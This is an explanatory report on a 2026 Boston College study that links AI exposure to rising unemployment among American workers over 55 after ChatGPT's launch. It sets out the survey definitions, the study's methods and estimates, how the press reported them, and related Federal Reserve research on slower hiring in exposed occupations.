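# The 2026 Boston College study of AI and early exits from work after 55

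## Leaving work late in life and exposure to AI

In *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, the economist Geoffrey Sanzenbacher (2026) found that Americans aged 55 and over whose jobs are more exposed to AI have become more likely to stop working since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The study's clearest result is a rise in unemployment. Its estimate of the change in retirement is small, although some news reports presented the findings as early retirement.

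The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College published the study as a short brief in June 2026. Until that spring, public worry about AI and jobs had centred on young people, especially graduates looking for a first job. Then, in April, the Wall Street Journal described workers near the end of their careers who had chosen to retire instead of learning to use AI. The article, excerpted in The Dangerous Economist's blog post *The Workers Opting to Retire Instead of Taking On AI* (2026), also attributed some of the decline in work among the over-55s to rising house and share prices. Sanzenbacher, in *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned*, a column of 17 July for the financial site MarketWatch, traced the study to the Journal's headline and to anecdotes about technology companies laying off older staff, who, unlike the workers in the Journal article, had not chosen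 to leave.

Coverage of the brief in July was divided in the same way. InvestmentNews' *AI may be nudging some older workers into early retirement, study finds* (13 July 2026) put retirement in its headline, but the article said that the increase was particularly in moves into unemployment. *Is AI Causing More Early Retirements?*, published by AARP, the membership organisation for older Americans, reported that workers in exposed jobs had become more likely to "quit or retire", and quoted Sanzenbacher as saying that people "just get out of town" to avoid learning a new technology. The Miami Herald's *Workers over 55 in AI-exposed jobs face new reality*, a 17 July piece from the financial site TheStreet, instead likened the departures to involuntary displacement. All of these accounts rest on the same estimates, and the underlying survey defines "unemployed" and "retired" more narrowly than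 people do in conversation, so readers need those definitions to judge between the accounts.

### What can follow a job

The study uses the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey from which the US government calculates the official unemployment rate. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month. They ask what each person did in a particular week, not whether the person is unemployed, and a computer assigns a status from the answers. Anyone who did at least an hour of paid work that week counts as employed.

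Here, an exit from work means only that a person had a job at one interview and did not have one a year later.

Ruth was an accountant until her firm closed her department. She has applied for two posts in the past month and could start at once, so she is unemployed. The definition requires that a person has no job, has taken some active step to find one in the previous four weeks, and is available to work. Sending an application counts as an active step, while merely reading advertisements does not. (People waiting for recall from a temporary layoff count as unemployed even if they are not searching.)

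Helen, a former web developer, now looks after her father. She is out of the labour force because she has no job and is not looking for one. Someone who stopped working and looking for work because of a long illness would also be out of the labour force. If Ruth gave up her search because she had concluded that employers thought her too old, she would move from unemployed to out of the labour force, even though her situation had not improved.

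Martin, a programmer, is also out of the labour force, but he tells the interviewer that he is retired. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Retirement Trends in United States, 2000-2022* (2022), the CPS counts people as retired if they are at least 50, say they are retired, and confirm through further questions that they are out of the labour force. A former police officer who draws a pension and works as a security guard is therefore counted as employed rather than retired.

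None of these labels shows why the job ended. Ruth would also count as unemployed if she had resigned because she disliked her firm's new software and then looked for another job. Martin may have planned his retirement for years, or he may have been laid off and felt more comfortable calling himself retired. A rise in unemployment is therefore evidence that people who left their jobs still want work, but weaker evidence that employers dismissed them. A rise in retirement would be similarly weak evidence that people left by choice.

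Leaving work does not usually mean retiring. In 2014, 12.8 million Americans aged 55 to 64 were out of the labour force, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. About 5.6 million of them gave retirement as the reason, and 5.1 million gave illness or disability. The gap between leaving work and retiring can be much wider in a crisis. Thompson (2025), in *The COVID Retirement Boom*, cites research finding that, among workers aged 55 to 79, the likelihood of leaving employment rose by 6.7 percentage points during the pandemic, while the likelihood of retiring rose by only 1.0.

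At 58 the distinction has financial consequences that it would not have at 68. Americans cannot claim Social Security, the public pension, before 62. According to the Social Security Administration's *At what age should I start receiving my Social Security retirement benefits?*, claiming early permanently cuts the monthly benefit by up to 30% compared with waiting until 67, the full retirement age for people born in 1960 or later. Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, generally starts at 65. Martin presumably has savings, a pension or a working spouse to cover the years between. Ruth may have none of these, and she is looking for work at an age when searches often fail. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers people who, between 2023 and 2025, lost a job they had held for at least three years because their employer closed or moved, had too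 little work, or abolished their position. In January 2026, 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64 were working again, compared with 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54.

Whether the "early retirement" headline turns out to describe Ruth depends largely on what happens to her next. *Retiring Earlier Than Planned* (Munnell, Rutledge and Sanzenbacher, 2019) compared when people working at around age 58 planned to retire with when they did. Some 37% retired at least a year early. Losing a job and not finding another was associated with a 27.6-point higher probability of retiring early. Among people who lost a job and found another, the probability was 6.6 points lower than it would otherwise have been. This contrast may partly reflect choice, since someone already considering retirement has less reason to look hard for a new job. Still, it suggests that unemployment at this age is often a transition to retirement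 or another job. A survey that checks on people only once, a year after they were last recorded in their old job, will include some who are still in that transition.

### Exposure and adoption

The study also considers AI exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Sanzenbacher gives the example of an editor of news articles. Generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code on request) can automate much of the editor's work of correcting spelling and grammar, verifying facts and figures, and assessing whether an article is readable. But the editor also has to come up with stories that will interest a particular audience, which Sanzenbacher thinks AI may struggle to do.

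The editor's job is highly exposed because so much of the checking can be automated, but the editor won't necessarily lose work. A publisher might decide it needs fewer editors, or editors freed from checking might produce so much more good material that the publisher wants more of them. Sanzenbacher points to bank tellers as a precedent: cash machines took over some of their tasks and made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and demand grew for tellers who could do the remaining tasks. How well the comparison applies to editors depends on how much of the job AI leaves to people. Sanzenbacher's boundary between checking and inventing is a judgement about current systems, and it will shift as they improve.

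Exposure therefore describes tasks and does not by itself predict what will happen to jobs. Digital Planet, the Tufts University research centre that supplied the study's exposure scores, also treats vulnerability to job loss as distinct from exposure.

AI adoption, by contrast, means actual use by workers or firms. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, in which half used AI in their jobs and 28% did so frequently, meaning at least a few times a week. The first figure includes people who use AI at work only a few times a year.

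Exposure to AI and actual use of it differ most clearly by age. Sanzenbacher finds that workers near retirement hold jobs just as exposed as those of people in mid-career, but use AI less. AARP cites research in which fewer than 18% of workers aged 50 to 64 used AI at work, compared with more than 30% of those aged 30 to 49. These figures predate the 2026 survey, and both shares have probably risen since.

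The study scores occupations, not individual workers, for exposure to AI. A 60-year-old accountant whose firm forbids AI gets the same score as one whose firm has automated half the office. The finding that exits rose more in exposed jobs therefore applies to work that AI could affect. The study does not measure whether any particular workplace had adopted AI.

### Four explanations for a late exit

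Sanzenbacher identifies three ways AI could change the length of a career, two that could shorten it and one that could lengthen it.

The first is replacement, in which AI takes over enough of an occupation's tasks that employers need fewer people, and some workers become unemployed or leave the labour force. In the editor's case, one person with good software might check the copy that used to occupy three. Age can matter even if AI replaces the tasks of older and younger workers equally, because employers still choose whom to keep and whom to hire, and may be biased against older candidates.

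Alternatively, workers may choose to leave to avoid learning AI. Their employer adopts the technology, or seems about to, and they decide that learning it is not worth the effort for the few working years they have left. Alexander Bick, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, described this to AARP as a question of return on investment, since a person six months from retirement gains little from a new skill. Some research on the spread of personal computers found early exits of this sort. Retirement is the obvious next step, but some of these workers would look for a job that AI does not affect. Anyone who moved straight into such a job would still be employed a year later and so would not appear in the study as an exit.

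The third route keeps people in work for longer. If AI makes older workers more productive, their wages may rise, and if it removes the tedious parts of a job, they may enjoy it more. Personal computers are again a precedent, since people who were comfortable with them tended to have longer careers. There is some reason to expect the same of AI. According to the Pension Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers*, older workers are on average better placed than younger ones to benefit from it, though less able to adjust to disruption. Workers have to use AI to benefit in this way, but an editor who never uses it can still be replaced by it.

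All three could operate at once, even within one occupation, and a comparison of exit rates shows only their net effect. A small rise in exits might mean that AI has done very little, or that many people left early while nearly as many delayed leaving.

A fourth possibility is that the exits have other causes, since older Americans have been leaving the labour force for reasons with no obvious connection to AI. Scheid (2026) attributes many departures among baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, to record stock market gains. The participation rate, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines as the percentage of the population that is working or actively looking for work, fell to 36.9% among people aged 55 and over in July 2026, the lowest since March 2005. Ageing contributes to such a decline even if behaviour doesn't change, because the group has no upper age limit and its largest generation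 is moving into its seventies.

The fall in participation does not confirm the Boston College result, because the two measure different things. Ruth was laid off but is looking for work, so she is still in the labour force and her layoff doesn't change the participation rate. The rate falls only because of people like Helen and Martin, who have left the labour force.

Other causes could still explain some of the study's findings. Because the study compares exposed occupations with the rest, any such cause must have affected exposed occupations more. Cuts to federal research funding, which Sanzenbacher mentions as a possible distortion, might have done so if exposed workers lost their jobs as a result. A stock-market boom might have too, because programmers and accountants earn more than painters and probably own more shares. But people who stopped working because they had become wealthy would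 more likely be retired than looking for work.

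## What the Boston College study did and found

### Following workers for a year

Interviewers for the Current Population Survey interview each household for four months in a row, stop for eight months, and then return for four more, which makes it possible to track people over time. Sanzenbacher selected people aged 55 and over who had a job at their fourth interview and looked at their situation a year later, at their eighth and last interview.

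Martin, the programmer, might have given his first four interviews between January and April 2023 and his last four between January and April 2024. The study would compare only April 2023, when he had a job, and April 2024, when he told the interviewer he was retired. If his employer had laid him off in June and he had found another job by March, he would appear as employed at both interviews. A consultant who was between contracts at the last interview would appear as an exit, even if a new contract began the following month. The exit rate is therefore the share of workers who are out of work on a particular date, and some of them will go back.

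The fourth interviews took place in three periods between January 2014 and April 2025. Sanzenbacher excluded anyone whose last interview fell between March 2020 and December 2021, because the pandemic would have affected whether they kept their jobs. He also excluded people whose fourth interview fell between December 2021 and November 2022, because their year began before ChatGPT's launch and ended after it.

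| Fourth interview | Last interview | Relation to ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 to February 2019 | January 2015 to February 2020 | Before |
| January to November 2021 | January to November 2022 | Before |
| December 2022 to April 2025 | December 2023 to April 2026 | After |

The study's "before" windows start over a span of 73 months, and its "after" windows over 29. Most of the earlier period falls before the pandemic, so the study largely compares the labour market of the mid-to-late 2010s with that of 2023 to 2026. It has 102,097 observations in total.

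### Scoring the occupations

The researchers then assigned each worker the exposure score of their occupation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Digital Planet calculated the scores by combining three measures by other researchers, according to its *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology*. All three draw on O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks and abilities involved in each occupation.

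The measure with the most weight, about 46% of the total, concerns large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues asked whether such a model could cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half. Human experts and GPT-4, one of OpenAI's models, judged the tasks separately, and both estimated that this was possible for 14% of them. Digital Planet averaged their ratings.

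Another 36% comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, who scored 2,069 work activities for their suitability for machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples). An activity suits machine learning if it has well-defined inputs and outputs, requires no special dexterity or physical skill, and does not require people to explain in detail how they reached a decision.

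Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans supplied the last 18%. They considered abilities instead of tasks, and used a crowd-sourced survey to judge how far AI could reproduce each of 52 human ones. AI does well at recognising speech, for example, but badly at anything that needs explosive strength. An occupation scores highly on this measure if it relies on abilities that AI can reproduce well.

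Written out, the score is:

exposure = (0.751 × language-model score + 0.590 × machine-learning score + 0.296 × abilities score) ÷ 1.637

The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of several measures that captures most of the variation among them. They are not based on data about which jobs have disappeared. The language-model measure covers 91% of occupations, the machine-learning measure 70% and the abilities measure 67%, so many occupations lack at least one score. When a score is missing, Digital Planet divides its weight between the others. An occupation with no machine-learning score gets about 72% of its total from the language-model measure.

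Web and digital interface designers score highest, at 100, followed by web developers (98.3), database architects (98.0), computer programmers (97.1) and data scientists (96.9). The longer ranking in Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* also puts court reporters, medical records specialists and journalists above 90. Roof bolters, who install supports in mine roofs, and operators of excavating machines in surface mines score lowest, at zero. Hospital orderlies score 4.2, operators of painting and spraying machines 5.0, and fibreglass laminators 6.3. The average in the study is 54. About a fifth of workers score below 30 and another fifth above 70.

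Digital Planet also forecasts job losses, and estimates that 55% of programmers' jobs are at risk over the next two to five years. Sanzenbacher preferred the exposure scores because using forecasts of job losses would have meant assuming part of the answer.

An occupation's score does not change over time. A programmer interviewed in 2014 gets the same 97.1 as one interviewed in 2025, although no tool like ChatGPT existed then. For the earlier years, the score identifies the kinds of job that AI would later be able to affect, so the study can show how people in those jobs behaved before AI could affect them.

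Sanzenbacher could only approximately match exposure scores to workers, because the CPS sorts jobs into broader categories than Digital Planet does. For example, loan officers and credit counsellors have separate scores but share a CPS category, so Sanzenbacher gave them an average weighted by the number of people in each job. Such averaging could make the study understate any effect of exposure.

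### Comparing exits before and after ChatGPT

People in exposed jobs differ from other workers in ways that affect how long they work. Sanzenbacher divided the sample at its median exposure score and found that, over the whole period, 11.7% of workers above the median had stopped working a year later, compared with 14.1% of those below it. The more exposed workers earned more on average ($1,410 a week, compared with $869), were more likely to have a bachelor's degree (50.6%, compared with 27.3%) and were less likely to work part-time. Someone with a well-paid desk job can usually keep working longer than someone who lifts patients or lays fibreglass, regardless of AI, so simply comparing the two groups would reveal little about the technology's effect.

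The study therefore uses a regression, a statistical model that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. In simplified form, it is:

P(exit) = Φ(a + b × exposure + c × exposure after launch + controls)

P(exit) is the probability that someone with a job at the fourth interview has no job at the last. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Economists call this type of model a probit regression.

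The equation includes a worker's exposure score twice. The first term is the score for every worker. The second is the score for workers whose fourth interview came after the launch of ChatGPT, and zero for everyone else. Martin, whose fourth interview was in April 2023, has 97.1 for both terms, while a programmer whose fourth interview was in 2016 has 97.1 for the first and zero for the second.

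The coefficient *b* therefore measures how exits varied with exposure before ChatGPT's launch, and *c* measures how that relationship changed afterwards. Sanzenbacher illustrates this with web developers and painters. Web developers probably had longer careers than painters long before 2022 because their work is less physical, and *b* accounts for that difference. *c* is meant to show whether web developers became more or less likely to leave, relative to painters, after the launch. How well it does this depends partly on the other terms in the model, and the published results list no separate term for the period after the launch.

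The controls cover age, race, marriage, number of children, education and whether the worker's spouse has retired. They also cover earnings, part-time and public-sector work, and employment in physical industries such as construction and manufacturing. Two more controls are the month of the interview and the Nasdaq index's return over the following year.

Sanzenbacher ran the regression four times, changing only the outcome. The broadest outcome covers anyone who was not working at the last interview. The other three cover only the unemployed, only those out of the labour force, and only those who described themselves as retired. These groups overlap. Martin, for example, would count as not working, out of the labour force and retired.

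### How exits changed

Sanzenbacher reports results for an 18-point increase in exposure, which is one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). That increase would take a worker from the average score of 54 to 72, just inside the most exposed fifth. The first column of figures below shows how exposure was related to each outcome before ChatGPT, and the second shows how much that relationship changed afterwards, both in percentage points.

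| Situation a year later | Before ChatGPT | Change after ChatGPT | Is the change significant at the 10% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not working, for any reason | −0.55 | +0.50 | Yes |
| Unemployed | −0.03 | +0.28 | Yes |
| Out of the labour force | −0.54 | +0.28 | No |
| Retired | +0.11 | +0.02 | No |

Before ChatGPT launched, a worker with 18 more points of exposure was 0.55 percentage points less likely to have stopped working a year later than an otherwise similar worker. Afterward, that difference shrank by 0.50 percentage points and almost disappeared. This amounts to about five more exits a year per 1,000 such workers.

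An increase of five in 1,000 is modest compared with the effects of some other factors on when people stop work. In the same regression, having a retired spouse raises the probability of an exit by 4.6 percentage points, about nine times as much.

Exposed workers were less likely to leave the labour force but no less likely to retire, as the small positive figure for retirement in the first column is not statistically significant. Their earlier advantage must therefore have come mainly from fewer exits for other reasons, such as illness, disability and caring for relatives. This is consistent with Sanzenbacher's view that people in exposed jobs worked longer because the work was less physical.

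The rise in unemployment after ChatGPT's launch stands out because exposure to AI had almost no relationship with unemployment before then. After the launch, older workers in exposed jobs were more likely to become unemployed than similar workers in less exposed ones.

A change is significant at the 10% level if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than a tenth of the time. The rise in all exits and the rise in unemployment both pass this test, and also the stricter 5% test that economists more often use. The rise in people leaving the labour force fails it, even though the table gives it the same size as the rise in unemployment, 0.28 points. (The two add up to slightly more than the total of 0.50 because the probit curve is not a straight line.)

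Exposed workers appear to be leaving the labour force as well as becoming unemployed. The appendix to the brief reports the average effect of one point of exposure across the whole sample, whereas the table above describes a worker who starts from average exposure. Multiplied by 18, the appendix figures come to about 0.22 points for unemployment and 0.31 for leaving the labour force, so by this calculation more of the additional exits are out of the labour force than into unemployment.

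The estimate for unemployment is more precise than the one for leaving the labour force. The appendix figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.39 points for the rise in unemployment. For leaving the labour force, the interval runs from a fall of about 0.12 points to a rise of 0.73. Relatively few people over 55 are unemployed at any one time, which makes a small increase easier to detect, while large numbers leave the labour force every year for many reasons. The study provides good evidence that unemployment rose with exposure, but it cannot establish whether unemployment rose by more than other kinds of exit.

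The estimate for retirement is also imprecise. It is close to zero, at 0.02 points, but its interval runs from a fall of nearly 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.4. A rise of that size would be larger than the estimated rise in unemployment. Sanzenbacher found no sign that exposed workers had begun to retire earlier, but the study could have missed a moderate increase.

If the estimates are right, hardly any of the additional people out of the labour force called themselves retired, so they would resemble Helen more than Martin. Some might be ill or caring for someone, and others might have given up looking for a job. The figures are too uncertain for more than a guess, but they give no particular reason to think that the people missing from the unemployment count had retired.

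### Predictions for six occupations

To show what the results could mean in practice, Sanzenbacher used the model to predict exits in six occupations. The table below gives those predictions as exits per year per 1,000 workers aged 55 and over.

| Occupation | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Additional exits | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painters | 135 | 137 | 2 | 1.5% |
| Nursing and home health aides | 148 | 154 | 6 | 4% |
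| Maintenance and repair workers | 123 | 134 | 11 | 9% |
| Management analysts | 105 | 122 | 17 | 16% |
| Accountants and auditors | 99 | 121 | 22 | 22% |
| Computer programmers | 87 | 111 | 24 | 28% |

The model predicts that before ChatGPT, 87 of every 1,000 older programmers would stop working within a year, and that afterwards 111 would. For painters, the figures are 135 and 137. The increase for programmers is 2.4 percentage points, or about 28% of the original rate. That percentage is high partly because so few programmers left before ChatGPT. Among painters, the same 24 additional exits per 1,000 would be an increase of only 18%.

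Sanzenbacher predicted these departures rather than counting them. For each occupation, he took the average characteristics of its workers, such as their education, earnings and marital status, and assumed average economic conditions for 2014 to 2025. The two predictions differ only in the term for exposure after the launch. If economic growth had increased the demand for programmers since 2022, for example, the prediction would not reflect it.

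The predictions also all depend on a single estimate. A programmer's score of 97.1 equals 5.4 standard deviations, and multiplying 5.4 by the 0.50-point rise in the earlier table gives 2.7 points. The probit curve reduces this to 2.4 because programmers start from a low exit rate. The other five figures come from the same calculation with lower scores. The prediction for roof bolters, who score zero, would be no change even if their actual exit rate had changed. The prediction for programmers would be a rise even if they had become less likely to leave, so long as exits had increased with exposure across occupations as a whole. The table therefore illustrates one general pattern rather than providing six separate pieces of evidence for it.

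The general pattern is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in all exits runs from about 0.06 to 0.98 percentage points for each 18 points of exposure. For programmers, that would mean about 3 to 45 additional exits per 1,000.

In a column about the study, Sanzenbacher contrasts a web designer with a house painter and gives painters a score of 5. But in Digital Planet's ranking, that score belongs to people who set up and operate coating, painting and spraying machines. The prediction of two additional exits may therefore apply better to those machine operators than to house painters.

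Even after the predicted increase, exposed jobs still have lower exit rates. Programmers leave less often than painters, and less often than maintenance workers did before ChatGPT. The earlier finding that exposed workers' advantage had almost disappeared applies to workers with similar education, pay and other characteristics, but programmers as a group are still better educated and better paid than painters, which keeps them in work longer. According to the model, the gap falls from 48 exits per 1,000 workers to 26.

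Sanzenbacher calls this an early analysis and advises caution. Cuts to federal research funding could have exaggerated the apparent effect of AI. A boom in AI start-ups could also be masking part of the effect, if new companies are hiring enough data scientists and other exposed workers to offset some of the losses elsewhere. In that case, exits could rise further once the boom ends or AI takes over the new jobs as well.

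### How news reports described the results

Most of the news coverage got the direction of the change right but was less reliable about where people went after leaving their jobs.

The headlines about retirement have the least support, because retirement is the outcome that changed least. An InvestmentNews headline suggested that AI was nudging older workers into early retirement, and Mugglehead's *AI may push older workers into retirement sooner, Boston College study finds* (2026) suggested the same. The InvestmentNews article itself, however, noted that the findings do not prove that AI caused the departures.

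The study's presentation may have contributed to the confusion. The brief labels its general equation "Probability of retiring", even though retirement is only one of the four outcomes, and the headline on Sanzenbacher's column says that AI may force some workers to retire earlier than planned. The headline is partly justified because losing a job late in a career often leads to early retirement. However, the study cannot show how many of the newly unemployed will retire.

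The phrase "quit or retire" in AARP's article also has little support, because the data do not show who quit and the retirement estimate barely changed. The article also described older programmers as up to 25% more likely to "leave the workforce", but that figure is the model's prediction for all exits from work, including exits by people like Ruth, who are still in the labour force.

The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers' careers early* was more accurate in reporting that people were becoming unemployed rather than retiring. This matches the statistically significant results but leaves out people who were neither looking for work nor retired, who could account for about half of the additional exits. The article also described exposed workers as more than twice as likely as others to have a degree, but they were slightly less than twice as likely (50.6% versus 27.3%).

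According to Mugglehead, the departures were evenly divided between voluntary exits and involuntary unemployment. This probably comes from the figures for leaving the labour force and for unemployment, which were both 0.28 points. But neither category shows whether a departure was voluntary.

TheStreet's article of 17 July presented the predictions for programmers and accountants as increases that had occurred. It also said older workers were leaving at an accelerating rate, but the study has only one estimate for the period before ChatGPT and one for the period after, which can show that exits rose but not that the rise is speeding up. The article's main contention was that the departures look like involuntary displacement. The study's best evidence for this is the rise in unemployment, but that rise does not show that employers dismissed these workers or that AI was the reason.

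## The view that AI is costing older workers their jobs

Those who think these exits are unwanted can point to the rise in unemployment that Sanzenbacher found, since people who count as unemployed are looking for work. Their argument does not require an increase in layoffs, though some news reports imagined employers pushing older staff out. Some older workers lose their jobs every year, and if those in exposed occupations now take longer to find another, more of them will be out of work at any given time.

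### Hiring in exposed occupations

The main evidence for this view comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), by Ahn and Carollo, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board. They used the same household survey as Sanzenbacher, from January 2012 to May 2026, but followed people from month to month, so they could separate the job-loss rate (the share of employed people who become unemployed each month) from the job-finding rate (the share of unemployed people who find work each month). Their main results cover workers of all ages.

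They scored occupations using the language-model ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which also make up almost half of Digital Planet's index. They then sorted workers into four groups by the share of their tasks that AI could speed up, and assigned unemployed people to the group for their last job.

| Share of tasks exposed | Typical occupations | Share of labour force | Average unemployment rate, 2012–2026 | Rise in unemployment since late 2022 (points) |
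|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | Cashiers, cooks, care aides | 34% | 7.6% | 0.4 |
| 25–50% | Managers, teachers, nurses | 43% | 3.4% | 0.4 |
| 50–75% | Accountants, secretaries, customer service staff | 19% | 3.9% | 0.6 |
| 75% or more | Software developers, programmers, bookkeeping clerks | 4% | 3.7% | 1.4 |

Unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.4 in the two least exposed. An ordinary slowdown would probably have raised it more among low-exposure workers, because their unemployment usually responds more to the state of the economy. The gap depends somewhat on how Ahn and Carollo treat people with no recorded occupation, most of whom are new to the labour force. When they estimated exposure scores for these people too, the rise in the least exposed group was 0.9 points.

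Most of the increase in the top group came from a drop in hiring. Its job-finding rate fell persistently after late 2022, and by more than in the other groups. Its job-loss rate also edged up more than theirs, but the difference was much smaller.

The top group contains only 4% of the labour force. It includes programmers like Martin, but accountants like Ruth are in the next group down, where unemployment rose by 0.6 points. Management analysts are in a still lower group, where unemployment rose no more than it did for cooks and cashiers. Sanzenbacher's model, which assumes that exits rise steadily with exposure, predicts 17 extra exits a year per 1,000 older management analysts. If older workers follow the pattern Ahn and Carollo found, that prediction may be too high, and the effect may be concentrated in a few occupations.

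Ahn and Carollo also measured AI adoption, which the Boston College study does not. For each industry, they estimated the share of online job advertisements that ask for skills in AI or machine learning. This measure is imperfect because it reflects what employers want from new recruits and can miss how existing staff use AI, but it corresponds fairly well with a government survey of AI use by firms. They split workers at the 2025 averages for exposure and adoption. Unemployment rose by just under 1 point among workers who were above average on both, about 24% of the labour force. It rose by about half a point among exposed workers in industries that had adopted less AI, and by 0.4 points among workers below average on both.

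A separate regression covers 2023 to 2026 and controls for age, sex, education and vacancies per unemployed person in each occupation. In a given month, unemployed people from high-exposure, high-adoption jobs were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find work than those from low-exposure, low-adoption jobs. Much of this gap existed before ChatGPT, because specialised jobs take longer to find. The fall in job-finding since 2022 is the evidence that something changed.

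Firms can cut back on hiring without dismissing anyone. From about 2025, workers in the most exposed occupations who stayed with their employer became more likely to report that their duties had changed, which suggests firms were reorganising work around the staff they had. Ahn and Carollo also suggest employers may be putting off decisions because they are unsure about the economy and what AI will be able to do. In that case, AI could be keeping Ruth out of work even if it had nothing to do with closing her department.

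Hiring can recover, and some signs suggest it has begun to. In the first half of 2026, job-finding and job-switching picked up among workers in high-exposure, high-adoption jobs, and vacancies rose relative to the number of unemployed people. Sanzenbacher's last interviews took place in April 2026, so a recovery that continued through the year would barely appear in his results. If slow hiring explains the rise in unemployment he found, that rise should shrink in later editions of the survey.

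### How slower hiring affects a one-year comparison

Sanzenbacher counted people who had a job at one interview and none a year later. That number depends both on how many people lose their jobs during the year and on how quickly they find new ones. A simple model shows how:

unemployed next month = unemployed now × (1 − job-finding rate) + employed now × job-loss rate

Suppose 1,000 people start with jobs, and each month 0.7% of workers lose their jobs and 23% of unemployed people find one. After the first month, 7 people are unemployed. During the second, one or two of them find work and another 7 people lose their jobs, so about 12 are unemployed. The number keeps rising, but more slowly, and after a year it is about 28, or 2.8%.

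If the job-finding rate is instead 20% and everything else is the same, about 32 people are unemployed after a year, or 3.2%. Employers end about 80 jobs over the year in both cases, but a survey with interviews a year apart would record more exits in the second.

This model is only an illustration. The 0.7% and 23% are close to the averages that Ahn and Carollo report for high-exposure, high-adoption workers of all ages since 2012, but the fall to 20% is an assumption. The model also excludes people who leave the labour force and gives everyone the same chance of finding work, however long they have been looking. Still, the increase of about 0.3 points is similar to the 0.28 points that Sanzenbacher found for each 18-point increase in exposure, so a modest slowdown in hiring could produce a result like his.

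A modest increase in layoffs could have the same effect as slower hiring. If the job-finding rate stayed at 23% and monthly job loss rose from 0.7% to just under 0.8%, the share unemployed after a year would also reach 3.2%. Sanzenbacher's data cannot distinguish between more layoffs and slower hiring. Either would hurt people who want to work, but policies that discourage layoffs would do little about slow hiring.

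### Job losers aged 55 to 64

The Current Population Survey also records why unemployed people are out of work, although the Boston College study does not use this information. Ahn and Carollo used it to distinguish people who had permanently lost a job from those who had resigned or were on temporary layoff. They then compared the jobs lost in 2022 with those lost by people searching for work in 2025 and 2026. The table shows the share who came from high-exposure, high-adoption jobs.

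| Permanent job losers | 2022 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 22.3% | 29.9% |
| Aged 25–54 | 23.5% | 31.1% |
| Aged 55–64 | 24.8% | 36.4% |
| Aged 55–64 with a degree | 38.8% | 55.7% |

This is the most direct evidence that older workers in exposed jobs are out of work against their will. The share rose by 11.6 points among people aged 55 to 64, compared with 7.6 points among those aged 25 to 54, and it rose even more among older graduates. Ahn and Carollo conclude that language models probably raised job losses disproportionately among people approaching retirement.

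That conclusion seems at odds with their finding that the job-loss rate hardly changed. The table covers everyone still searching, so slower hiring can raise a group's share even if no more of its members lose their jobs, but it looks like slower hiring could explain only part of the shift. Relative to everyone else in the pool, the number of older job losers from high-exposure, high-adoption jobs grew by about 70%. A fall in the monthly job-finding rate from 23% to 20%, for example, would lengthen the average search by only about 15%, from 4.3 months to 5. Either older workers' chances of finding a job fell by much more than that, or more of them lost their jobs.

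There are also less worrying explanations. Few respondents in any month are permanent job losers aged 55 to 64, so the shares could change a good deal by chance. Ahn and Carollo's definition of high adoption may also have contributed. They fixed the cut-off at the 2025 average, but the share of advertisements mentioning AI grew sharply in 2024 and 2025, so some industries probably counted as low-adoption in 2022 and high-adoption later. This reclassification cannot easily explain everything, because it should also have increased the share of older job losers from low-exposure, high-adoption jobs, but that share fell from 6.9% to 5.6%.

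### Finding work again after 55

Older people already had more trouble finding work before AI became widespread. In the official survey of displaced workers, people aged 55 to 64 who lose a long-held job are considerably less likely than younger people to be working again when interviewed. Ahn and Carollo's regression implies that an unemployed 60-year-old is about 3 percentage points less likely to find a job in a given month than a 40-year-old with the same education and a similar previous job. The estimate is imprecise, and it counts people who stop looking for work, which older people may do more often, as not having found a job.

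Long job searches also seem to be common among older workers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Economists have found an answer to slowing cognitive decline*, reports that people over 55 make up about 35% of those unemployed for more than 24 weeks. Ahn and Carollo put people aged 55 and over at about 16% of all unemployed people in 2023 to 2026. If both figures are right, older people's share of the long-term unemployed is more than twice their share of all unemployed people. But Rogelberg attributes the 35% only to an unnamed analysis from April 2025, so it is better treated as a rough indication.

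Part of the difficulty may be that older workers, according to *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (2025), are less resilient after losing a job and less likely to move to another sector or occupation. This matters more if AI reduces hiring across a whole occupation. A 35-year-old programmer who cannot find a programming job might retrain as a teacher, but a 60-year-old would have fewer years to recover the cost.

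Employers may also be reluctant to hire older people. Sanzenbacher raises this possibility and refers to work on it by Briggs, Butrica and D'Elia of the Urban Institute, but his study does not measure it. Lower re-employment rates do not prove that employers discriminate, because older applicants may be more selective, expect higher pay or be able to afford to stop looking. A convincing test would compare how employers respond to similar applicants of different ages, ideally before and after AI became widespread. Nayak, Gautam and Varanasi (2026) interviewed 21 older workers in India, whose average age was 57, for *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI* and found worries about outdated skills and competition from younger colleagues. Those worries could discourage people from applying, but they do not show how American employers behave.

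Because some people stop looking for work, a rise in unemployment could understate the number who want a job and cannot get one. In an appendix, Ahn and Carollo examined movements into and out of the labour force. Over the whole period, people with more exposure to AI were less likely to leave the labour force, whether from a job or from unemployment. But people outside the labour force who had worked in the industries that have adopted the most AI became less likely over time to take a job or start looking for one. The participation rate of people from these industries also fell after the pandemic.

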